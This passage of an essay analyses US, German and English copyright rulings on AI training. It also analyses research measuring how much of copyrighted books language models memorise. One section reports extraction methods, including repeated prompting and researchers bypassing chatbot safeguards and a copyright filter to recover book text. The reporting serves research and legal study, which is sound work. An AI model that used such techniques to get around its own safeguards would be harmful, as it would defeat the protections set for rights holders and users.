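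Three rulings matter most so far. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against the developer in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Two trial judges in San Francisco ruled that the developers' training was fair use in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta.

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but an appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Most of the big AI cases are in California and New York, where judges can use the reasoning in all three decisions but don't have to follow any of them.

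### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross closed its legal search engine in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. It lost its appeal on 29 September 2026 (Brinsa, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, 2026).

Ross's contractors drew questions from Westlaw's headnotes, attached four to six passages from judicial opinions to each question, and rated each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross's program therefore learned which passages answer which questions partly from the work of Westlaw's editors.

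The ruling covers 2,243 headnotes. Ross's own expert had found 2,830 that closely resembled the contractors' questions and differed from the wording of the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed those 2,830 and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 were copied.

In 2023 Judge Bibas declined to decide fair use without a trial in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross. He reversed himself in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters. By then Ross was bankrupt and its technology "decidedly niche", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), so most people cared about the ruling for what it might imply about generative AI.

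On the first fair use factor, the purpose of the copying, Ross argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers while Ross showed them to nobody. The Third Circuit accepted that training a program "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But Ross used the headnotes to build a product that helps people find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for, and the court considered Ross's use "minimally transformative" at best.

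Ross also relied on Google Books and Sega v. Accolade, the two precedents that supporters of free training like most. The court distinguished both, as Brinsa explains. Google Books helped readers find books and might lead them to buy one, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw. Accolade had to copy Sega's programs because it had no other way to reach the unprotected parts. Ross had about ten million judicial opinions that it could have used to write its own questions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. The court rejected that reason, writing that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

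The fourth factor, harm to the market, also favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross compared itself with Westlaw in advertisements, charged similar prices, and hoped to replace it. In the trial court, Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market in AI training data, an argument that can be criticised as circular. The appeals court had less need of that argument because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

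The second factor slightly favored Ross because headnotes are largely factual. On the third factor, Ross pointed out that it had taken a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross hadn't needed any of them.

The main dispute about the decision is how far it reaches. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system generated nothing, that it used material with little creativity, and that it competed more directly with the plaintiff than a chatbot does with most authors. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, takes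 the view stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

Some of those defendants probably are at risk. A company that trains on recorded songs and sells a song generator to people who want songs closely resembles Ross. A general chatbot is a harder case, because people use it to write emails, fix code and plan holidays, so its purpose seems different from a novel's.

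The Ross decision is more awkward for the output-only rule than for AI training in general. Ross asked the court whether fair use protects training for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs", as reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The court said no on these facts, because it considered the purpose of the training rather than the outputs.

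### Bartz v. Anthropic

In his 23 June 2025 ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's training, its scanning of print books and its library of pirated files as separate uses. This allowed him to excuse some of the copying without excusing all of it.

He called training "exceedingly transformative". In his view, Anthropic's models learned from the books to write something different, as an aspiring writer does when reading. He wrote that the case would have been different if the authors had alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work.

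The authors argued that Claude would harm their market by producing a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since that too leads to competing books. He reasoned that copyright exists to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition. He also refused to count the loss of possible licence fees for training as market harm.

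He held that the scanning was fair use on a narrower ground. Anthropic had bought the print books and destroyed each one after scanning it, so the digital copy replaced the print one in a more convenient format. Anthropic didn't share the scans outside the company.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the books for training, but it kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup considered building a permanent library a separate use that was not transformative. On the fourth factor, each pirated book replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. He also doubted that any developer could justify pirating books it could have bought, even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them.

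Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this a "somewhat nuanced path". It has practical appeal because developers may learn from books as long as they pay for them like everyone else. But it is hard to reconcile with a rule about outputs. The copies that cost Anthropic the most were the pirated files in the library, which were inputs, and many of them contributed nothing to any answer Claude gave.

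### What $1.5 billion paid for

After his ruling, Alsup let the authors sue over the pirated library on behalf of other authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had downloaded. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work infringed, with the highest figures reserved for wilful infringement, and the owner doesn't have to prove any loss. For 500,000 works, the total could be from $375 million to $75 billion.

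Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work. A federal judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside roughly $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. That is about 7% of the fund. For many books, the author has to share the payment with a publisher.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but the settlement covers only about half a million works. Many of the files were duplicates. The class also left out books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time, which excluded many foreign and self-published authors from payment.

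The deal settled claims over Anthropic's past conduct with the listed books and required the company to destroy the pirated files, but not any models. It didn't license future training, and authors can still sue over outputs that copy their books.

Anthropic agreed to pay $3,000 a book to end a lawsuit over piracy in which it might have owed far more. People sometimes mistake that figure for the going rate for training on a book, but Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, which requires no payment.

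The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training, so others can rely only on one trial judge's reasoning. Both sides had reasons to accept this, since Anthropic kept a favourable opinion and avoided a potentially ruinous trial, and the authors got money they might have lost on appeal.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. Chhabria wrote that training a generative model on copyrighted works without permission would be unlawful "in many circumstances", although many people remember his decision as a second ruling that training is legal. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and offered almost no evidence for the right one.

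The authors included the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had talked to publishers about licensing books to train its Llama models, but it gave up and downloaded the books from pirate sites.

Chhabria found the first factor easy to decide. People read books for entertainment or instruction, while Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a paragraph or write code. He considered this use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains. Alsup had treated the piracy as a separate wrong, but Chhabria thought a court should judge the downloads by their purpose, which was training. He thought piracy might still count against a developer if it helped keep the pirate sites going.

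The authors told Chhabria that Llama could repeat parts of their books, but the experts' tests got no more than about 50 words from any book, which was too little to hurt sales. The authors also said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular and agreed with Alsup that lost fees didn't count.

The remaining argument was competition from AI-written books, which he thought could well have won the case, but the authors had barely raised it. Meta had produced evidence that Llama had no effect on their sales, and they offered nothing meaningful in reply. He therefore ruled for Meta, adding that because this wasn't a class action, the decision affected only these thirteen authors and not the countless others whose books Meta had used. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them with file-sharing software,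 which can upload and download at the same time.

Chhabria was also unpersuaded by warnings that an adverse ruling would stop the technology. He wrote that developers expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars and would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them enough. Google would have to answer the same objection to its argument about licensing costs, although Chhabria was considering books, not every page on the web.

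EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes both June 2025 decisions as limited to the evidence before the judges. That description fits Chhabria's decision in Kadrey better than Alsup's in Bartz. Another author could win before Chhabria by bringing the evidence that was missing in Kadrey, but Alsup's reasoning about schoolchildren would apply to almost any author who couldn't show an infringing output.

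In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already disagreed on a novel question. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports the request. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Sega v. Accolade*.

### Market dilution

Chhabria's theory is known as market dilution. Suppose a company copies ten thousand romance novels and trains a model on them. The model learns what romance readers expect and can write a passable novel in minutes for almost nothing. Its users offer thousands of these books for sale, and none of them copies a sentence, character or plot from the originals. Some readers buy them instead of novels by people, and others give up searching because there are so many. Human novelists sell fewer books or have to charge less, and some stop writing.

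Copyright law does not normally protect against competition alone, but the market dilution theory links the competition to copying. The company copied the novels, those copies helped give the model its ability, and the model's output reduces the novels' sales. The fourth fair use factor is "the effect of the use" on the market for the work. If the use is the training, then those lost sales are arguably an effect of the use, even though every book the model wrote is lawful by itself.

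Chhabria expected more harm to news stories and ordinary genre fiction than to the work of established authors. He thought that readers who want a book by a famous author would still buy it, but that large numbers of cheap competing books might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because teaching children to write doesn't let one person produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. Defenders of training meet the same objection about scale when they compare a model to an art student, but in a fair use case the objection has a basis in the statute, because the fourth factor considers how much a use harms the market for the original work.

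Alsup's argument is still serious. In the usual fourth-factor case, a copy gives people some of what they would have bought the original for. A new romance novel that shares only a genre with an older one gives them nothing that the older book's author owns. If that kind of competition counted as harm, Accolade's rival games should have hurt its fair use defense more.

Supporters of the market dilution theory can answer that Accolade released only a handful of games and still had to write them. The U.S. Copyright Office also supports the theory. In a brief against Ross, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, joined by the Writers Guild of America West and others, called market dilution a "recognized and compelling" harm. But Ross's search engine was a plain substitute and wrote nothing that could flood a market, so the Third Circuit's decision offers little help to either side on this point.

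Proof may be the bigger obstacle. A novelist would have to show that her sales fell, that AI-written books were the reason, and that the defendant's model wrote enough of them to matter. This would be hard because readers rarely know which model wrote a book, and may not know that a model wrote it at all. She would also have to deal with a comparison to a model trained only on old novels and licensed ones. If that model would write romances just as well, then copying her book made no difference. The comparison favours developers because one book almost never makes a difference by itself.

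Courts have a partial way around the problem of tracing a particular lost sale to a particular book. Under the fourth factor, they also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Copying one romance novel may harm nobody, but letting everyone copy all of them might harm the whole genre. It is unclear whether judges will take this approach. Chhabria was willing to and Alsup wasn't, and no appeals court has chosen between them in a case about generative AI.

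Under Google's proposal, an author who could prove that AI training on their work led to lost sales would still have no copyright claim over that training.

### The Justice Department and the OpenAI cases

A group of lawsuits in New York, known together as In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation, may bring a better answer. In November, *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Google, called it the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the matter. CCIA argues that training is fair use, but authors and publishers would probably agree that the litigation is that important. The plaintiffs include The New York Times, which alleges that ChatGPT repeated its articles almost word for word, so the judge must consider outputs as well as training.

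Any appeal would go to the Second Circuit. That court ruled that Google's scanning of millions of books was fair use, but it also ruled against Texaco's photocopying and the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books, so neither side can be very confident of winning.

In 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of fair use in the OpenAI litigation. The White House had earlier said that the courts should decide whether training is lawful. The two positions are compatible, since a judge will still decide, but the government is now arguing for one answer. The filing is the most useful official support for Google so far, because the Copyright Office had concluded that some training is fair use and some isn't.

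The filing doesn't bind the judge, who may or may not find it persuasive. While its appeal was pending, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI. In September, Thomson Reuters told the court that the statement didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost the appeal later that month. A court could consistently hold that training a general chatbot is fair use and that training a direct competitor isn't, so Ross's loss is weak evidence of how a New York judge will treat the government's view.

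### The suits against Google

The oldest of the cases against Google, In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation, began in 2023 and is before Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose. Authors and artists are suing over the use of their work to train Google's models. The two sides have argued over whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone in the same position, but Lee had not ruled on that as of October 2026.

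Her ruling on class certification could matter as much as any later decision she makes on fair use, because few novelists can afford to sue Google over one book. In Bartz v. Anthropic, class certification turned a dispute with three authors into a $1.5 billion settlement.

In September seven textbook authors asked to join the case and lead a group of their own. Both sides opposed the request, as PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors' bid* (2026) reports. The authors' and artists' lead lawyers said the proposed class already covered textbook copyright owners. Google called the request "too little, too late" and said the textbook authors' arguments supported its view that ownership, licensing and damages must be proved separately for each work. Lee is due to hear the motion on 6 January 2027.

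Google tells governments that it can't license the web because nobody knows who owns most of it, and it tells Lee that the owners can't sue together because ownership differs from book to book. Both statements may be true, but if both arguments succeed, most authors will have no practical way to be paid, before or after training. This is a good reason to decide the fair use question on its merits and not on how hard it is to establish ownership.

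Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and Scott Turow filed a narrower and perhaps more dangerous suit in July 2026. *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini* (Southern, 2026) reports that the files Google allegedly misused to train Gemini included works supplied for Google Books, Google Play Books and Google Scholar, its search engine for academic papers.

If the publishers can prove this, Google will find it hard to rely on Alsup's approval of Anthropic's scanning of paperbacks, because Anthropic had bought those books outright. The contracts may cover what else Google could do with the files. A breach of contract wouldn't decide the copyright claim, since fair use can excuse a copy that the owner has forbidden, but a judge might well be less sympathetic to a company that used its partners' files without telling them.

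The 2015 decision about Google Books wouldn't settle it either, since a court weighs each new use of the same scan afresh.

Musicians have also sued Google, and there it argues instead that YouTube's terms of service licensed the use. The standard terms let YouTube reproduce and adapt uploads in connection with the service and YouTube's business. If those terms cover training a Google music model, Google had permission and doesn't need fair use.

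Musicians could reply that nobody uploading a song thought they were agreeing to help build an AI that writes songs. Courts usually care more about the words of a contract than about what one side had in mind, so this argument may not be enough. Musicians might do better to argue that a separate AI product isn't part of YouTube's business, or that the person who uploaded a particular song had no right to license it. If Google won because of YouTube's terms, the ruling would not help other AI companies. Udio, which Sony accuses of extracting recordings from YouTube, has no such terms to rely on.

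In another dispute, a California judge ruled in June 2026 that a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, would have to sue Google and five other AI companies separately instead of in one case, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. Separate cases, which the companies had wanted, make the litigation more expensive for the writers and conflicting rulings more likely.

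### Which claims the output-only rule would end

Some of these claims are clearly about training and others about outputs, but several depend on how broadly one reads Google's phrase "publicly available web data".

| Claim | Where it comes up | Under the output-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Copying open web pages to train a model | OpenAI cases | Ends |
| Market dilution from lawful outputs | Kadrey v. Meta | Ends |
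| Training on recordings that anyone can play on YouTube | Musicians' suit against Google | Probably ends |
| Training on a competitor's subscription material | Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Ends if the rule covers all training; may survive under Google's wording |
| Downloading and keeping pirated books | Bartz v. Anthropic; publishers' suit against Google | Unclear |
| Training on files supplied for another service | Publishers' suit against Google | May survive, because the files are not web data |
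| Passing pirated books to other people | Kadrey v. Meta | Survives |
| Answers that copy a work | OpenAI cases | Survives |

Google isn't asking Congress to enact its proposal, so judges would have to adopt the rule themselves. That would be hard, because they have to assess each use separately. Even Judge Alsup, who was more favorable to developers than Judge Chhabria or the Third Circuit, ruled only on the copies at issue in his case.

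Google would gain little from the rule under Alsup's reasoning where it trained on lawfully acquired works and no infringing outputs reached users, because it would probably win anyway. The rule would help Google a great deal under Chhabria's reasoning, because it would remove the argument he thought most likely to defeat a developer. It would offer much less protection against piracy claims, the only kind in these three cases that has cost a generative AI company a lot of money.

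## Does a trained model contain copies of the works?

The American fair use rulings concern copies that developers made while building a model. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) points out that no American court has yet decided whether the model itself contains a copy. Judges have rejected some early, much broader claims that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data.

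Google's distinction between training and outputs depends on whether a trained model contains copies of the works. If the weights hold a copy of a novel, a developer may infringe the copyright by storing them, and again by letting other people download them, before anyone prompts the model. The novelist would then have a claim over the model itself, even if she could find no infringing output.

The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley et al., 2025) reports 105,029 downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from one website in May 2025. American courts award statutory damages per work, not per download. But they can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and it is hard to remove one novel from a model and keep the rest.

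### How a model can hold a passage

A model has memorised a passage if someone could recover a near-exact copy of it from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call it "extraction" when a user deliberately gets the model to output that copy, and "regurgitation" when the model outputs it whatever the user intended. A model may have memorised text that nobody has yet found a way to extract.

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model some text from a book and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. The match has to be long, because any competent model can complete a common phrase without having seen it in that book. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

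A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability that it produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it, each calculated from the text so far. For a passage of 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This product shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of the whole 50-token passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, it is about 61%. Most sentences could continue in many sensible ways, so the correct tokens in an unfamiliar book usually get much lower probabilities than these, and the product is close to zero.

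Cooper and colleagues tested whether luck could explain such matches by using books published after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. In one of them, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no 50-token passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The researchers counted a passage as memorised only if its chance was at least one in a thousand, so luck is a very poor explanation for the passages they counted.

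Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so a prompt that fails to produce a passage once may succeed later. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.01, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 299 attempts give a 95% chance. When p is 0.001, reaching 95% takes 2,995 attempts.

Hardly anyone would send the same prompt 299 times to get 37 words of a novel, especially since a user without the book couldn't tell which answer was correct. But if a million people each sent the prompt once to a company's model, and the probability p of getting the passage was 0.001, about a thousand of them would receive it.

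### How much of a book models retain

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. At every tenth character of a book, they prompted the model with 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They then calculated how much of the book was in passages that the model would produce with more than a given probability.

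The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in Kadrey v. Meta. The percentages in the column headings give the chance of success on a single attempt.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
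| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which includes both novels. Llama 3.1 70B retained practically all of one and practically none of the other. The researchers also got the model to write a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page Harry Potter book from the first few words of the opening chapter.

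Most of the 200 books, like Kadrey's, showed little memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. AI companies cite averages like this to call memorisation a rare bug. The average is accurate, but a model with that average could still contain several complete novels.

Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one book and not another. Models are more likely to memorise popular books, because passages from them appear many times online. Larger models generally memorise more. Developers' choices also matter. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4% and 6%.

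A low score doesn't prove that the text is missing from the model. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Someone who can supply 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time probably has the book already, so the result is better evidence about what the weights contain than about any threat to Morrison's sales.

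The same distinction applies to the evidence in Kadrey v. Meta, where the experts' tests extracted no more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book. Cooper and colleagues, however, found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both findings can be right, because Cooper and colleagues were looking for about 37 words at a time. A model can retain a book in hundreds of short pieces without producing a readable chapter for a user.

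Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because outsiders can't inspect the weights and the companies add safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. By that measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book, in a run that cost $2.44, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

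The researchers had to bypass safeguards to obtain 95.8% of the book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also had to work around a copyright filter that had interrupted some early Gemini runs.

Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. None of the four models produced any text from a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. The companies have all released newer models since, and these figures don't show how much text the newer models retain.

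*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that altered versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, a result that has interested people preparing lawsuits. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. It counts any match of five consecutive words, and Cooper's invented example, "two cups on the table", could appear in almost any novel. The experiment also produced roughly 100 times as much text as the book contained, which made chance matches more likely. The prompts could contain wording close to the book's, and the paper had no control experiment to show how a book the model had never seen would score.

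Cooper helped to develop competing measures and so isn't neutral, but the objection is good, because a measure of memorisation is hard to interpret if nobody knows what it gives when there is nothing to memorise. Cooper accepts that some of the paper's longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it plausible that altered models would reveal a lot of memorised text. The 85–90% figure is unproven but may still be right.

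This variation makes class actions harder. An author can't prove that a model contains her novel by showing that it contains Harry Potter, or even another of her own books, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that memorisation claims are ill-suited to being heard as a group. That would help Google oppose class certification in California, but it wouldn't help much with claims over pirated downloads, since a download is a copy whether or not the model has memorised the book.

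### Lemley and Cooper's test

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented the defendants in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper is a computer scientist at Yale. In their 2026 article, they ask what American courts will probably do once someone proves that a model has memorised a work.

The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", and defines fixing as something done by the author or with the author's authority. As the newsletter Writers Bloc points out, this means, read literally, that an unauthorised copy is not a copy. Courts have sensibly ignored that reading for decades, but this leaves them without a statutory definition they can apply directly to a model.

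Older cases don't fit trained models well either. An MP3 file plays the same song every time, but a model may produce a passage on one attempt and something else on the next. The courts in those cases didn't have to decide whether information that may or may not reproduce a work is a copy of it.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find a copy of a book in a model only where extracting the book is "straightforward". By that test, Llama 3.1 70B presumably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Its weights also hold scattered fragments of many other books, which someone could recover with enough effort, but those fragments wouldn't count as copies of the books.

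They think this is the most likely result under current law, but they call it "unsatisfying as a policy matter" and suggest changing the law. The 2025 study, which both of them worked on, gives part of the reason. A rule that treats models as copies would burden open-weight developers most, because publishing weights distributes whatever they contain, while keeping them on a company's own servers does not. The study finds no good policy reason to treat open-weight developers more harshly than closed ones.

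The study also warns that damages could ruin a developer whose model mostly produces lawful text. But it doesn't recommend protecting every model, because developers have some control over memorisation. For example, they can remove duplicates from the training data. A developer who deliberately repeated particular books would deserve less sympathy.

"Straightforward" also has no numerical threshold, so a court would have to decide whether it covers a passage that takes three attempts, or 299. The answer could change after a model's release. If somebody discovers an easier prompt, a previously lawful file might then contain an infringing copy, although nobody has altered it.

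Lemley and Cooper's functional test resembles Google's position in that outputs would supply the evidence, but the same evidence could support a broader claim. If a model's answer reproduced J. K. Rowling's book, the output-only rule would let her sue over that answer. The functional test would let her use the answer to show that the weights contain the book, and then sue over the weights and every download of them.

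The developer could still claim fair use. Cooper and colleagues think this defence is strong for a company that keeps its model private and produces only non-infringing answers, because the memorised text is then like the printouts Accolade made of Sega's programs. They think the defence is weaker for a company that sells or releases the model, because the model itself is the product.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

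GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. Very simple prompts were enough to make ChatGPT output complete lyrics, including those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025).

The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It held that a court can establish memorisation by comparing a work with what the model produces in response to a simple prompt (LG München I, 2025). PwC's *LG München* summarises the court's reasoning that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the lyrics were physically fixed in the model's parameters, and that it didn't matter that people could perceive them only indirectly, by using the model.

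OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court distinguished between preparing the training data, training the model and using it afterwards. The exception exists to permit analysis, and the court thought that lyrics that stay in the model after training no longer serve any analysis (Mondaq). According to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, the court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because a user who types a simple prompt doesn't take over liability for the result.

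Researchers make the same inference about storage as the court did. But song lyrics are about the easiest text for a model to memorise, because they are short and appear on many websites. The ruling doesn't mean that ChatGPT's models contain a typical novel. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026).

### GEMA v. Suno

The same chamber of the Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, which concerned music rather than lyrics. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style for six works, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They then compared the results with the originals.

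Suno replied that its model stored no training data and contained only mathematical patterns and relationships, according to CMS. The court accepted that the model represented music as probabilities, but held that a work can be fixed in probability values. Like the U.S. Copyright Office, it compared the model to compressed files such as JPEGs. PPC Land reports that the court relied on the fact that the model always calculates the same result from the same input and internal state. Randomness enters afterwards, when another part of the system selects from that result. Because Suno kept the model on servers in Germany to serve German users, the court found that it had made copies there.

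One song took four attempts with the same prompt, while "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176. One success in 176 attempts suggests a probability of roughly 0.6%, though one success is too few for a reliable estimate. Under Lemley and Cooper's test, that song would probably not count as easy to extract. The Munich court considered the number of attempts irrelevant to whether the model contained the song.

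The number of attempts did matter to GEMA's claim under the European right of making available. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains that the court rejected this claim because a user who may need 176 attempts can't really choose when to get the song. GEMA won on the broader right of communication to the public.

The musical evidence is weaker than the textual evidence in the OpenAI case. These outputs resembled the originals without matching them exactly, and making 176 versions of a song and picking the closest raises the chance of a coincidental likeness. The original lyrics may also have pushed the model towards a similar rhythm. It would have helped to know how often a model that had not been trained on these songs would write tunes this close to them. The judges instead made the musical comparison themselves and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. The recordings were in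 Suno's training data, though, which gave the judges one good reason to suspect memorisation.

The court also wrote that if developers can't yet prevent memorisation, the European mining exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works. In the same judgment it acknowledged that "Not all models memorize their training data." A developer starting to train a model would then not know whether the exception applies, since that depends on what the model retains. The court declined to refer the case to the EU's highest court, whose adviser has since touched on trained models in the case about Google's chatbot.

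### A German view of American fair use

Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the Munich court applied American law to the training copies. It researched that law itself and decided that all four fair use factors weighed against Suno.

The court found that Suno's copying was not transformative, because its model had produced songs that closely resembled the originals. It also held it against Suno that the company had bypassed YouTube's technical protection to extract the recordings. The works were highly creative, and Suno had copied them in full. The court thought the outputs could replace the originals in the market and required Suno to prove otherwise. The service had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, so even one close imitation in every 176 prompts could result in many imitations.

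The court distinguished its case from the American rulings for Anthropic and Meta on the ground that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown infringing outputs, whereas GEMA had. This reasoning resembles Edward Lee's view that training may itself be unlawful if the model routinely repeats its training material.

LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop copying the works in the United States to train a music model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order has practical force for Suno, even though the judgment isn't final and American judges don't have to follow the Munich court's reading of American law. Under the output-only rule, GEMA could still have sued over the imitations, but it couldn't have used them as grounds for an order against the training or the model.

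### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Getty had already dropped its claims over training and outputs. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported or dealt in an article that was an "infringing copy" of its photographs.

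Getty argued that the model counted as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright, whatever the weights contained. It didn't claim that they contained those photographs. The judge accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file qualifies, but she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Slaughter and May explain that the court found Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored Getty's works, so it wasn't an infringing copy even if its developers had used copies to build it.

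The English and German decisions conflict less than PPC Land suggests when it presents them as two readings of the same technical question. The Munich judges had outputs that matched particular songs and asked where else the songs could have come from. The English judge had no evidence or claim before her that the model had memorised photographs. She assumed it had learned from pictures without keeping them, which is a fair description of how most models treat most works. The rulings therefore don't show that image models never memorise works or that language models memorise everything.

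The judge in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called "a pure question of law" that no court had considered before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). The appeal won't decide whether Stable Diffusion stores pictures.

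If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in Britain because of how its developer made it, even if nobody could recover a photograph from the weights. Matthew Sag argues that a developer could train a model abroad and then bring it home. That argument would then fail in Britain for any model whose training would have infringed copyright had it taken place there.

Developers might still be able to avoid the ruling by offering British customers a web version of the model but no download. Taylor Wessing (2026) point out that Stability imports its weights into Britain only when someone downloads the model, because the web version runs on servers abroad. Suno couldn't make the same argument in Munich because it had put copies of its model on servers in Germany.

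## Can copyright be enforced on outputs alone?

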